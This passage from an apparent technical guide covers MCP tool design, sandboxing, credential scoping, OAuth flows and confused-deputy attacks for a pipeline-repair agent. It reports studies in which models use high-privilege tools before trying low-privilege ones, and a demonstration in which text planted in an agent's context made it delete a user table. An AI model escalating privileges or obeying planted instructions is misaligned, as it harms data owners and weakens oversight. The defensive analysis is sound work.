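The definitions of `search` and `execute` take about 1,000 tokens. Carey estimates that a conventional server with one tool per endpoint would need 1.17 million, more than the largest models could read at once. Cloudflare's server can also run with code mode off, which uses about 244,000 tokens according to its documentation, reproduced in Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*. The saving exceeds 99% either way, but the nearly fivefold gap between the two figures shows how much such comparisons depend on how concisely someone writes the conventional definitions.

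### The token arithmetic

Suppose a host connects the repair agent to several servers with 200 tools in total, and each tool's definition takes 250 tokens. The host then sends 50,000 tokens of definitions every time it runs the model. If the model runs eight times during an investigation, it processes 400,000 tokens of definitions.

Ten logs of 1,000 lines each, at 20 tokens a line, add 200,000 tokens to the model's input. If the agent then has to attach those lines to an incident ticket, the model must write them all out again as the argument of another call. That takes another 200,000 output tokens, for which providers charge several times as much as for input. Copying so much text also gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

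| | Direct calls | Script |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 50,000 per model run | About 500 for two stubs |
| Results the model reads | 200,000 | About 150 |
| Copying results into another call | 200,000 | 0 |
| Writing the script | 0 | About 100 |

The script also needs a definition of the code tool, which takes a few hundred to about 1,000 tokens, and perhaps a search for the right stubs.

These figures overstate the difference in cost. Providers store the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge less when the host sends it again. At a 90% discount, close to what large providers offer, 50,000 stored tokens cost as much as 5,000 new ones. The stored tokens still take up space in the context.

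A lakehouse can also shrink many results before returning them, without a sandbox, because an SQL query is itself a small program. To find how many trips have no fare, an agent can send `run_query` a statement that counts them and read one number instead of 10,000 rows. Scripts help more with information that SQL cannot reach, such as job logs, lists of runs and data from other services.

The definitions are also a problem only when there are many. The seven methods in the taxi example would take 1,750 tokens. For larger catalogues, a host can keep direct calls and load definitions on demand. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) estimates that a server with 80 tools takes about 55,000 tokens if the host loads every definition, while two general tools for finding and calling the others take about 170.

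### Measured savings and task success

*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared the two approaches under a plan fixed in advance. Three open-weight models worked on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools, including tools for logs, billing and deployments. A program checked the final state of the simulation instead of relying on the model's report. Rai also repeated the code runs with stubs that did not describe what each tool returns.

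| Model | Success, direct calls | Success, code | Success, code without return descriptions | Tokens per task, direct | Tokens per task, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 | 4,362 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 | 5,112 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 | 7,553 |

Code execution used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than direct calls. It clearly raised success rates for Qwen and Nemotron, while Gemma's small gain could be chance. Without return descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with direct calls. A platform team should therefore write output schemas before offering code execution. Rai wrote the return descriptions by hand and refined them on practice tasks, so automatically generated ones may help less.

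Qwen could get about half of its token saving without code. When a small model chose the relevant tools and Qwen called them directly, the total fell from 26,602 tokens to 15,099. The advantage of code grew with the number of tools. In a smaller trial with ten tasks and 200 tools, direct calls used 148,047 tokens per task, while code used 7,766. With 2,000 tools, direct calls failed every task because the tool definitions did not fit in the context, while code solved nine of the ten.

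The simulated tools returned results instantly, and the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, so the exact figures may not carry over to real platforms. In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) tested ten real MCP servers and also found code more efficient. With three OpenAI models, it used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns, at similar quality on most tasks.

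Direct calls did better on some three-server tasks, where the model, when writing a program, left out a condition it could have noticed by working step by step. They also sometimes did better on open-ended reading, such as summarizing Wikipedia articles or forum threads. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault is similarly open-ended, since one log line may change what the agent should look at next. Counting errors across ten logs follows a fixed procedure, so it suits a script.

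The evidence on newer commercial models is more mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 function-calling problems. Eleven did at least as well with code as with direct calls, and two versions of GPT-5.6 gained 10.6 percentage points. The other three fell by 20 to 27 points because they wrote the escape code for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made any longer script fail. Averaged over all 14 models, direct calls scored 78.6% and code 77.0%.

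Patel and colleagues attribute the three failures to older model generations, but one of the three is from March 2026, and a smaller model from August 2025 did not make the error. A team should test whether its own model can write working scripts rather than infer this from the model's age.

When a task required many independent calls, code used fewer tokens than direct calls only above about 26 calls, because its instructions took up a fixed amount of space. At 48 calls, code used 3,535 tokens and direct calls used 5,097. Claude Sonnet 5 made all its direct calls correctly up to 70 at a time but failed completely at 100, where code still succeeded. The test has a serious limitation for data work because its functions only returned their own arguments, so it measured whether models could write the right calls but not whether their scripts could use real results.

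Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports that code reduced token overhead by 53% in a test of one multi-step task with 38 tools. But with direct calls, the model finished the task in 10 tool calls with no failures, because it had every schema in its context. With code, it needed 15, including lookups and retries. The research firm AIMultiple measured 78.5% fewer input tokens with code but 2.2 times as many output tokens, so the saving in money is again smaller than the saving in tokens.

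Agents with a code tool do not always use it. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work in realistic products, access to code sharply reduced MCP calls on the tasks that needed the most tools, and scores often rose. On tasks where the models chose not to write code, cost and scores stayed nearly the same. This supports offering code alongside direct calls, since an agent that does not need code seems to lose little.

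Removing everything except code is riskier. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced the built-in file and shell tools of two coding agents with one code tool:

| Agent | Type of task | Change in cost with only a code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Computation | −24.6% |
| Codex | Computation | −6.7% (could be chance) |
| Codex | Editing a code repository | −19.9% |
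| Claude Code | Editing a code repository | +14.4% (could be chance) |

Success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Claude Code had to write a script for every file edit, and most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed. Repairing a pipeline involves both analysing data and editing the pipeline's files.

### Approval and authority

When an agent calls tools directly, a host can show an engineer the call to `merge_branch` and wait for approval. If the agent writes code instead, the host may show a whole program, and an engineer who approves it approves every call it might make, including calls inside loops and conditions that depend on data nobody has looked at yet.

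Where the sandbox runs determines whether anyone can still check individual calls. In Varda and Pai's design, each call leaves the sandbox through the agent's host, so the host still receives `merge_branch` and its arguments and could hold that call while the script waits. Red Hat's server could do the same because it sits between the sandbox and the other MCP servers.

In Cloudflare's later design, the client sees only `execute` and a string of code, so the protections that work for narrow tools lose most of their value. The schema accepts any string, as it does for `run_query`. An annotation has to describe the worst thing any script could do. A gateway that reads the tool's name from the request header gets `execute` whether the script lists jobs or deletes a table.

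The single tool also gives the agent access to every operation the connection allows. Cloudflare limits this access on the server, where the access token carries only the permissions the user selected when connecting. Even a badly written script cannot exceed them. But the limit applies to the whole connection, so every script the agent runs can use a permission needed for one step of a repair.

A script can also fail after it has already changed the platform. For example, it might create a branch, start a pipeline and then crash on a misspelled key. The model will probably write a corrected script that starts from the beginning, which creates a second branch unless the wrapper detects the first. An agent that calls the API directly can continue from the last step that worked.

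Felendler and colleagues conclude that code execution gives attackers more opportunities, because tool results and error messages can influence the programs that the agent writes and runs next. Several of their test attacks worked without escaping the sandbox, by misusing functions it was supposed to offer. In a pilot by Rai, by contrast, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded no more often against agents that wrote code than against agents that called tools directly. The pilot had only six tasks, and Rai wrote the attacks, so it is weak evidence that the risk is equal.

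### What the sandbox must restrict

A direct call can do only what its tool does, but a program can do whatever its environment allows. The sandbox therefore becomes a security boundary. Anthropic lists isolation, resource limits and monitoring among its requirements, and warns that these bring operating costs which direct calls avoid. At a minimum, the sandbox has to restrict the following:

| Resource | Restriction |
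|---|---|
| Files | No access to the host's files; at most a temporary folder for the task |
| Network | No general access; the tool functions are the only way out |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox; the host adds them to each call |
| Time, processor and memory | A fixed limit, after which the host stops the program |

Red Hat's main sandbox is a container, an environment that the operating system isolates. It runs as an unprivileged user, with no network access and a read-only file system. API keys stay outside the container, and the host adds them when it forwards a call. Cloudflare's isolates have no file system and no environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and they block outbound requests by default. In Cloudflare's developer documentation, the generated code likewise gets a function for making requests but never the key.

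Choosing which functions a sandboxed script can call requires as much care as isolating the sandbox. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents a script from printing or sending them, but the script can still misuse them, because every permitted call carries the engineer's authority. Similarly, a script without network access can still send data out through a permitted tool, such as one that posts messages.

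Red Hat found a flaw in its second sandbox, which is for machines that cannot run containers. This sandbox uses Pyodide, a version of Python made for web browsers that relies on the browser for isolation. Outside a browser, Pyodide left a connection between the Python code and the program running it, which a script could have used to reach files, the network and stored keys. Red Hat now closes this connection before any generated code runs and rejects scripts that try to reopen it. The container sandbox never had the flaw, and Red Hat prefers it for almost every use. A team that adopts a ready-made sandbox should find out what environment its designers assumed, and test whether a script can reach files, the network or keys.

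A repair also runs code outside the agent's sandbox. When the agent edits the taxi pipeline and calls `run_pipeline`, the lakehouse executes the new functions. Tagliabue and Greco describe similar restrictions on these functions. Bauplan runs each one in an isolated process without internet access, and reads and writes the tables for it. The owner can also check a pipeline's declared packages against an approved list. Without these limits, an agent could get around a strict sandbox by putting code that the sandbox would block into a pipeline.

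### Direct calls, scripts or the command line

Agents can also reach many platforms by running command-line programs, such as GitHub's `gh`. In *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2025) reported that he had stopped using MCP with coding agents because command-line utilities and libraries reached the same goals more effectively. Models learn to use popular programs during training, and the host doesn't have to send a definition for each command.

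*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how much this saves. Seven agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, performed the same task on GitHub, from finding an issue to opening a request to merge a fix. When the same program and model completed the task through both MCP and the command line, MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens. The median ratio was 0.93, so the paper called the comparison inconclusive.

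Two minimal agent programs without MCP support completed all eight of their runs in the main test, at the lowest cost. A command line is therefore enough for this kind of work when a mature command-line program exists. The one agent program that fetched MCP definitions on demand used about a third as many tokens as those that sent all 44 definitions every time. It also differed from them in many other ways, so fetching definitions on demand may explain only part of the gap.

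*Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents equivalent operations through MCP and the command line. MCP again used more tokens on some tasks and fewer on others. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, one model made 57.1 calls per task with MCP and 46.9 with the command line. Each call used about the same number of tokens, so most of the extra tokens came from taking more steps rather than from longer definitions.

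The command line has two drawbacks for a data platform. A company's lakehouse client is probably much less familiar to models than `gh`, so an agent is more likely to use options that don't exist. A shell also lets an agent do far more than a set of typed functions would, and Carey considers it much easier to attack than an isolate. If an engineer has already logged in to the client on the same machine, the agent may be able to read the stored credential as well as use it.

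| Situation | Usually the better choice |
|---|---|
| A few calls, or a next step that depends on reading the last result | Direct calls |
| A change that someone should approve | Direct calls |
| Many similar calls, long results, or data from several services | Code execution |
| Thousands of operations | Code execution with search |
| A well-known command-line program and a machine that already isolates the agent | Command line |

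Cloudflare's documentation recommends a single code tool with all the stubs when the set of tools is manageable, and its search-and-execute design when the API is too large for the context.

The repair agent can combine direct calls with scripts. The platform team could put the read methods (`list_jobs`, `get_job_logs`, `get_table_schema` and `run_query`) into the sandbox as functions and keep `create_branch`, `run_pipeline` and `merge_branch` as direct tools. The agent could then search ten logs in one script, while every change would still be a separate call with its own name and schema that could be submitted for approval. The database would have to enforce read-only access for `run_query`, as with direct calls.

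## Working out and limiting what the agent is permitted to do

A model can request only what its tools offer, and the credential behind those tools determines which requests the platform will carry out. If the lakehouse's MCP server holds an administrator key, one flaw in the check that keeps `run_query` read-only is enough to let the agent delete tables. A team therefore has to work out what each credential allows and remove any permissions the task does not need.

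### Mapping the permission surface

For each tool, the team records the credential it uses, the operations that credential allows, the data it reaches and the arguments the model controls. Suppose all seven tools in the taxi example run on a single administrator key. The first two entries are then the same for every tool, since the key allows every operation on the platform. The other two differ:

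| Tool | Data it reaches | What the model controls |
|---|---|---|
| `list_jobs` | The status of every job | The status filter |
| `get_job_logs` | The log of every job | The job and the number of lines |
| `get_table_schema` | The columns of every table | The table and branch |
| `run_query` | Every table | The whole SQL statement and the branch |
| `create_branch` | Every table, through the new branch | The source branch |
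| `run_pipeline` | Every table the pipeline's code names | The pipeline, the branch and the code |
| `merge_branch` | Every production table | The branch to merge |

The `run_pipeline` tool is broader than its schema of two short strings suggests. The agent edits the pipeline's files before running them, so the model also controls their contents.

Next, the team takes the union of what all the tools can do, because the model can call any of them at any time. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. The union has to cover every server the host connects to, including any messaging service that could send tables outside the company.

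Finally, the team subtracts the permissions the task needs from those the agent's key grants. A platform with 40 tables and separate permissions to read, write and delete each one has 40 × 3 = 120 table permissions. To repair the taxi pipeline, the agent must read two source tables (trips and zones) and both read and write two output tables (A and B), which requires four read permissions and two write permissions. An administrator key grants all 120, so 114 of them, or 95%, are unneeded.

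The count is useful for comparing credentials, but it gives every permission the same weight. Deleting a production table counts the same as reading the list of taxi zones. The team should review the 114 permissions by name, starting with those that allow destroying data or exposing personal information. It should also list permissions that apply to things other than tables. A repair requires reading logs, creating branches and starting runs, while an administrator key may also allow creating users and issuing new keys.

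The count of six needed permissions is an estimate. They are enough for the NumPy fault, but if bad rows came from a table further upstream, the agent would have to read that table too. The team can grant some extra reads in advance or have the agent stop and ask. Granting extra reads is usually better if the tables hold nothing sensitive.

A map of tools and tables can omit some of the agent's authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies least privilege, the principle of granting only what a task requires, to the amount of data a tool returns and to what an agent passes to a sub-agent. For example, a repair agent might delegate reading logs to a second agent, which doesn't need permission to write tables.

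The map also goes out of date. According to *MCP-38*, servers request additional permissions as they gain features, and nobody removes those permissions when the features disappear. A change in a server's tool list is a good reason to redo the map.

### When there is no single smallest grant

On the example platform, an administrator can grant each of the 120 permissions separately, so each task has one smallest set of permissions that is enough for it. Many platforms only offer permissions in bundles. A scope, which is a named permission attached to an access token, may cover hundreds of operations. Two scopes can then each be enough for a task, while each allows something the other does not.

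*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) measures how often this happens in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Each table gives, for every scope *s*, the set M(*s*) of operations that *s* allows. A grant F is a set of one or more scopes, and A(F) is the union of the operations they allow. F is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant F is minimal if no other sufficient grant F′ has A(F′) ⊊ A(F).

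Of 2,822 tasks built from Google's groupings of its methods, 3.2% had more than one minimal grant. For Microsoft Graph, the API to Microsoft's cloud services, the share was 30% to 33%, depending on the type of permission. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the percentages do not measure how often working agents run into the problem.

One of the Google cases concerns BigQuery, a data warehouse. An agent that has to read a project's metadata can use either of two scopes:

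| Scope | Methods allowed | Services reached | Can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | Yes |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | No |

A team worried mainly about damage to its data would choose the read-only scope, while one worried mainly about leaks might choose the narrower scope. A vendor's risk ratings may not help with this choice. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4, and it gives a 4 to two permissions that are each enough to manage certain access grants, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11.

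Letting a model choose the grant is also risky. Xu had six frontier models choose from lists of sufficient grants, scoring each grant by its operations, writes, services and administrative reach. In 22.1% of 1,708 decisions, the model picked a grant that another option matched or beat on all four measures. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

### What agents do with spare permissions

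Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents reliably avoided using them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. The model could complete each task with any of six tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. The simulation made calls to the low-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as lost connections, and gave the model up to five turns.

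Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks while a suitable low-privilege tool was still untried. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Repeated failures made models more likely to use a high-privilege tool. GPT-5.2 used one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35.

Withholding a permission is safer than relying on the model not to use it. Failed calls are normal during a pipeline repair, and infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates in the test, though newer models may show more restraint.

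### How broad permissions are in practice

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) was an early large study of what MCP servers can do to the machines they run on. It covered the source code of 2,562 servers listed in the directory MCP Market. A program parsed the code, excluding third-party libraries, and matched its function calls against a list of sensitive operations.

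| Resource | Example of a sensitive operation | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | Reading or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Allocating memory directly | 25 | 1% |

These figures show how many servers use powerful operations, but not how many need them. A web search server, for example, has to open network connections. The study is therefore better evidence that servers should be isolated than that most of them have excessive permissions.

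The paper's conclusion that less popular servers are riskier seems to rest on a mislabelled table. The paper says that servers with at most ten GitHub stars account for 1,837 sensitive calls, but the totals for all the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they apparently count servers, not calls. Read that way, the table shows system operations in 45% of the servers with at most ten stars and in 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000, so popularity is no evidence that a server needs little access.

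*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring unneeded permissions. It examines the code of 254 MCP servers that connect to SQL databases, found by searching two collections with 10,862 servers in total. It compares the database privileges specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, using three levels: reading, writing and administration.

In 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher permission level than the code used. For 47 servers, they specified full control of the database, although the code in 31 of those contained only statements that read or insert rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata. The study also found working passwords or connection strings in the published code of 46 servers.

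The comparison can both overstate and understate excess permissions. It leaves out SQL that exists only at runtime, so a server whose model writes its own queries may need more access than its code suggests. The three levels are also coarse, so an account that can read 40 tables counts as a perfect match even when the server needs only four. The study also records what the instructions recommend, which is not always what users grant.

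Developers were granting software more permissions than it needed long before agents existed. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions, but the applications needed only 1,896. Much of the gap comes from wildcards, which grant every operation matching a pattern. Developers of MCP servers probably do the same, and an agent is more likely than an ordinary application to use permissions it does not need.

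### Choosing the credential

A team can give the repair agent an administrator key, an existing service account, a token that an engineer delegates to it, or a role made for it. The table below assumes that the service account can read and write to all 40 tables, and that the engineer can read all of them and write to ten, including A and B.

| Credential | Table permissions | Unneeded | Name in the platform's log |
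|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator key | 120 | 114 | The key's owner |
| Shared service account | 80 | 74 | The account |
| Engineer's delegated token | 50 | 44 | The engineer |
| Role made for the agent | 6 | 0 | The agent |

Bauplan's *MCP Server* warns users against giving the server an administrator key, even though the server blocks writes to `main`. The warning makes sense because someone who steals the key, or an agent that uses Bauplan's command line, can use the key without going through the server and so avoid that check.

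Users can easily ignore the warning by accident. If the user does not specify a credential, the server uses the default profile on the machine where it runs, according to Bauplan's *Advanced Configurations*. An engineer whose default profile holds an administrator key then gives the agent that key without deciding to. Glama's *Bauplan MCP Server* lists 33 tools, including ones that delete tables, branches, namespaces and tags. Fixing the NumPy fault requires none of these deletion tools.

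A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so it keeps working when an employee leaves. This makes it convenient for unattended jobs. But Ma and colleagues explain that a database identifies only the account, so it cannot distinguish a reporting server from a maintenance server that uses the same login. Both servers get every permission that either needs. In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues gave a reporting server an administrative account and planted text in the agent's context. The server then deleted a table of users' names and email addresses, and the database logged the deletion as an authorized operation.

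With a delegated token, the agent acts as the engineer who asked for the repair. The engineer cannot use the agent to reach data they could not already access, and the platform's existing row and column rules still apply. But the engineer's permissions cover their whole job, which is much more than this repair requires. The platform's log may also not show whether the engineer or the agent ran a query, unless it records the client as well as the user.

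A role made for the agent can hold exactly the six table permissions, and an administrator can revoke it without locking anybody out. However, somebody has to write a role for each pipeline or group of pipelines and extend it when a legitimate repair fails for lack of access.

The team can also divide the role among the tools. In *Permissions on the Loose*, applications with one policy for all their functions could have dropped 74% of their permissions, compared with 41% for those with separate policies for individual functions. Only 52 applications had separate policies, so this is suggestive at best. Dividing permissions also does not by itself make them narrow, since those 52 applications could still have dropped 41%. For the repair agent, the read tools could use a read-only credential, and the branch and pipeline tools could use a second one that can write A and B on branches. Neither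 credential needs the right to merge into production.

If several people use the agent, its role may give access to tables that some of them are not allowed to see. The platform should then permit only what both the agent's role and the user's own permissions allow. If an engineer can read 30 tables and the agent's role covers four, the agent should read only those of the four that the engineer can also read.

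### How a remote server authorizes a client

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorization server signs the user in and issues an access token, which the program sends with every request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* sets out the rules as of July 2026.

The process starts when the client sends the lakehouse's server a request without a token. The server refuses it with status code 401 and names the scopes that the request requires:

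```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="jobs:read tables:read"
```

The full header also gives the address of a metadata document, where the client finds which authorization server to use. The client then needs its own identifier. The preferred method is to publish a document about itself at a web address and use that address as the identifier. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets any program register itself with the authorization server. The July version deprecates this method but keeps it for compatibility.

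Next, the client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The engineer signs in, sees the requested scopes and approves them. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for an access token. Under a protection called PKCE, the client must also present a random secret whose hash it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

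The client must name the token's intended MCP server in the `resource` parameter, and each MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it. A token restricted to one server in this way is called audience-bound. If the engineer also connects the host to a malicious server, that server receives only a token for itself, which the lakehouse will not accept.

Suppose the agent has read the logs and now calls `create_branch`. The token covers only reading, so the server responds with status code 403:

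```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="branches:write",
                         error_description="Creating a branch needs write permission"
```

The client can now start a step-up, in which it requests a new token that includes the missing scope. The engineer approves the addition and the client repeats the call. Under the specification, clients should limit their retries so that an agent does not keep requesting a scope the engineer has refused.

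Step-up authorization, in which a client requests extra scope, works best when the user is present. A client acting on its own behalf, such as an unattended repair agent, may attempt a step-up or give up. If it attempts one, no engineer is there to see a consent page, so the authorization server's policy alone decides whether the agent gets the extra scope. The team has to set that policy in advance, just as it would write a role.

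Client support is uneven too. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026) that the editor offered no way to approve an extra scope during a session, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole process. This is a single report about an old version, but it shows why a server's developer might prefer to request every scope at the start.

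The July revision also tightened the rules for how clients deal with authorization servers. A client may use many of these servers, and a malicious one can trick it into handing over a code that an honest server issued. This is called a mix-up attack. Clients must now check the issuer's name when a response includes it. Model Context Protocol also forbids clients to reuse credentials from one authorization server with another. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes these changes as established OAuth practice that the specification now spells out.

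### How broad access returns

If the 401 response omits the list of scopes, the client requests every scope in the metadata field `scopes_supported`. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose scopes for a particular service, and that the user and the authorization server can still narrow the request. The field is supposed to list only the minimum scopes needed for basic use, but the same guide says that developers commonly publish every scope they have. An engineer who wants a pipeline fixed is then likely to approve a long list of scopes.

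Suppose the lakehouse lists the scopes `tables:read`, `tables:write` and `tables:delete`, each covering all 40 tables. If the server leaves one parameter out of a header and the client therefore requests all three scopes for an administrator, the client gets the same 120 table permissions as the administrator key.

Step-ups add to the problem over time. When a client requests a new scope, it includes all the scopes it requested before, because otherwise the new token might lack permissions that the agent still needs. The repair agent's token might grow like this:

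| Step | Scope added | Scopes on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs and tables | `jobs:read`, `tables:read` | 2 |
| Create a branch | `branches:write` | 3 |
| Run the repaired pipeline | `tables:write` | 4 |
| Merge the branch | `main:merge` | 5 |

If the agent then reads another log, it does so with a token that can merge into production, so an instruction planted in that log could exploit far broader access than one planted in the first. Tabata presents retaining scopes as helpful for long-running tasks, and it does spare the user repeated prompts. The specification has no matching procedure for clients to drop a scope after use. A team can compensate by having a separate client with its own token do the merge, or by starting each repair with a new authorization. The second measure is more important when the client has refresh tokens, which let it obtain new access tokens without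 asking the user again, because broad access can otherwise outlast the task by weeks.

The guide also recommends that servers return the missing scope along with related scopes often used together, to reduce the number of prompts, and it permits them to add scopes the client may need soon. Each addition is reasonable from the user's point of view, but together they bring the agent closer to having the full list of scopes.

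Companies can now skip individual consent pages. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension, stable since 2026, lets administrators grant access to MCP servers from the company's central login system. This removes a decision that many users would make carelessly, but if one administrator grants overly broad access, every employee gets it.

Even a well-chosen scope may be too coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes specify a type of operation but not its arguments. A scope can allow an agent to make transfers, but it cannot limit the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. A later OAuth standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can include such values, but then each call needs its own approval.

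The lakehouse has the same problem. A token with `tables:read` and `tables:write` covers 80 table permissions, but the repair needs only six. The platform's own access rules have to remove the other 74. A call should succeed only if the token's scopes and the role behind it both allow the operation. The guide lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a mistake.

### Servers without this protection

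Authorization is optional in MCP. Servers on the web that support it should follow the process above, but local servers that use the stdio transport should not. With stdio, the host starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The server gets its credentials from its environment, usually from a variable or a configuration file.

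A local server therefore issues no 401 challenge and uses no scopes or consent page. It has whatever access its key allows on every call. For a local lakehouse server, the choice of key is the main limit on the agent, so an administrator key does more harm there than on a remote server that checks scopes.

Many remote servers also lack protection. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses, and confirmed 7,973 live servers by opening an MCP connection to each.

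| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that a company had exposed by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The search engines cannot reach servers on private networks, so the shares cover only servers visible from the internet.

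OAuth did not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. In 81 servers, an attacker could weaken or bypass PKCE. In 114, anyone could register a client that sent authorization codes to an address of their choice. An attacker would still have to persuade a user to open a link and approve the request, but 72 of the servers made this easier because their consent page did not show where the code would go. The failure rate for OAuth servers in general may be lower, because the test required dynamic client registration and the researchers could not test servers behind strict company controls.

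### Token passthrough

An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work. In token passthrough, the server forwards the token it received from the client to that service without checking that the token was meant for the MCP server. The specification forbids this. The server must accept only tokens issued for itself, and it needs a separate token for the other service.

Token passthrough undoes the benefit of audience-bound tokens. If the lakehouse's MCP server accepts any token that the lakehouse's API would accept, someone who steals a token from an unrelated program can use it through the MCP server. The lakehouse may also treat requests as if the MCP server had already checked them. The lakehouse's logs may attribute the MCP server's calls to another program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

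Bauplan's server has a similar option, documented by Glama, in which a user puts a Bauplan API key in a request header and the server uses that key for its calls to the lakehouse. Bauplan's hosted server also authenticates users by their Bauplan API key. The risk is smaller than in the general case because Bauplan makes both the server and the platform. The design also improves on a shared service account because each user's calls carry that user's permissions. But the same key works for both the MCP server and the platform, so anyone who obtains it can bypass the server and any limits it adds.

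### Two kinds of confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. An agent can easily become one. If an attacker plants text in a log that leads the repair agent to delete a table, the attacker needs no password, because the agent's own credential is valid. Even without planted text, an analyst who isn't allowed to see payroll data could get the payroll table by asking an agent with a broad service account, because the database checks only the service account's permissions.

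An MCP server can be confused in this way too. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 servers and ran some of them to see whether they checked who was calling. In 2,846 (46.4%), authorization was missing, or the server stored it after one caller's approval and applied it to later calls from anyone. One of these servers passed callers' arguments unchecked to the version-control program Git, which let attackers run commands on the server's machine.

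The analysis missed about one in ten of the authorization checks in a hand-examined sample, so it probably counts some protected servers as unprotected. The danger also depends on who can reach a server. Stored authorization is a minor issue for a stdio server that only one host can call, but on a shared server it lets one employee act with another's permissions.

In MCP's security guidance, "confused deputy" usually refers to a narrower attack on OAuth. It concerns an MCP server that acts as a proxy for another company's API. The attack is possible when four conditions hold together:

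- The proxy uses one fixed client identifier with the other company's authorization server, whichever MCP client is asking.
- MCP clients can register themselves with the proxy.
- The other company's authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and skips the consent page from then on.
- The proxy does not ask for consent of its own for each MCP client.

Suppose an engineer has already connected a genuine client through the proxy. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives the attacker's own website as the address for authorization codes, and sends the engineer a link. When the engineer clicks it, the other company's authorization server recognises the proxy's identifier and the cookie, so it approves the request without showing a consent page. The proxy receives the approval, treats the attacker's client as legitimate, and sends a code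 to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the API as the engineer.

Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers they studied connected users to an outside service in this two-stage way, and that all 119 let clients register themselves. They did not count how many met all four conditions.

To prevent the attack, the Model Context Protocol requires the proxy to show its own consent page before it contacts the other company. The page must name the client, list the scopes and show where the code will be sent, and the proxy must remember the decision for that client only. This would stop the attacker's link but not the analyst's payroll request, because in that case the client is genuine and the engineer who connected it did consent. To handle that request, the server must check each caller's own permissions, and the agent must have a narrow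 role that limits what it can fetch for anyone.

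## Prompt injection through the data that tools return

A narrow role limits what an attacker can do through the repair agent, but the attacker can still give the agent instructions by getting text into something it reads.

Tool results enter the same context as the engineer's request, so text in a table cell, a log line or a support ticket can change what the agent does next. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of the input as if the programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, but nobody has found an equally dependable separation for language models.

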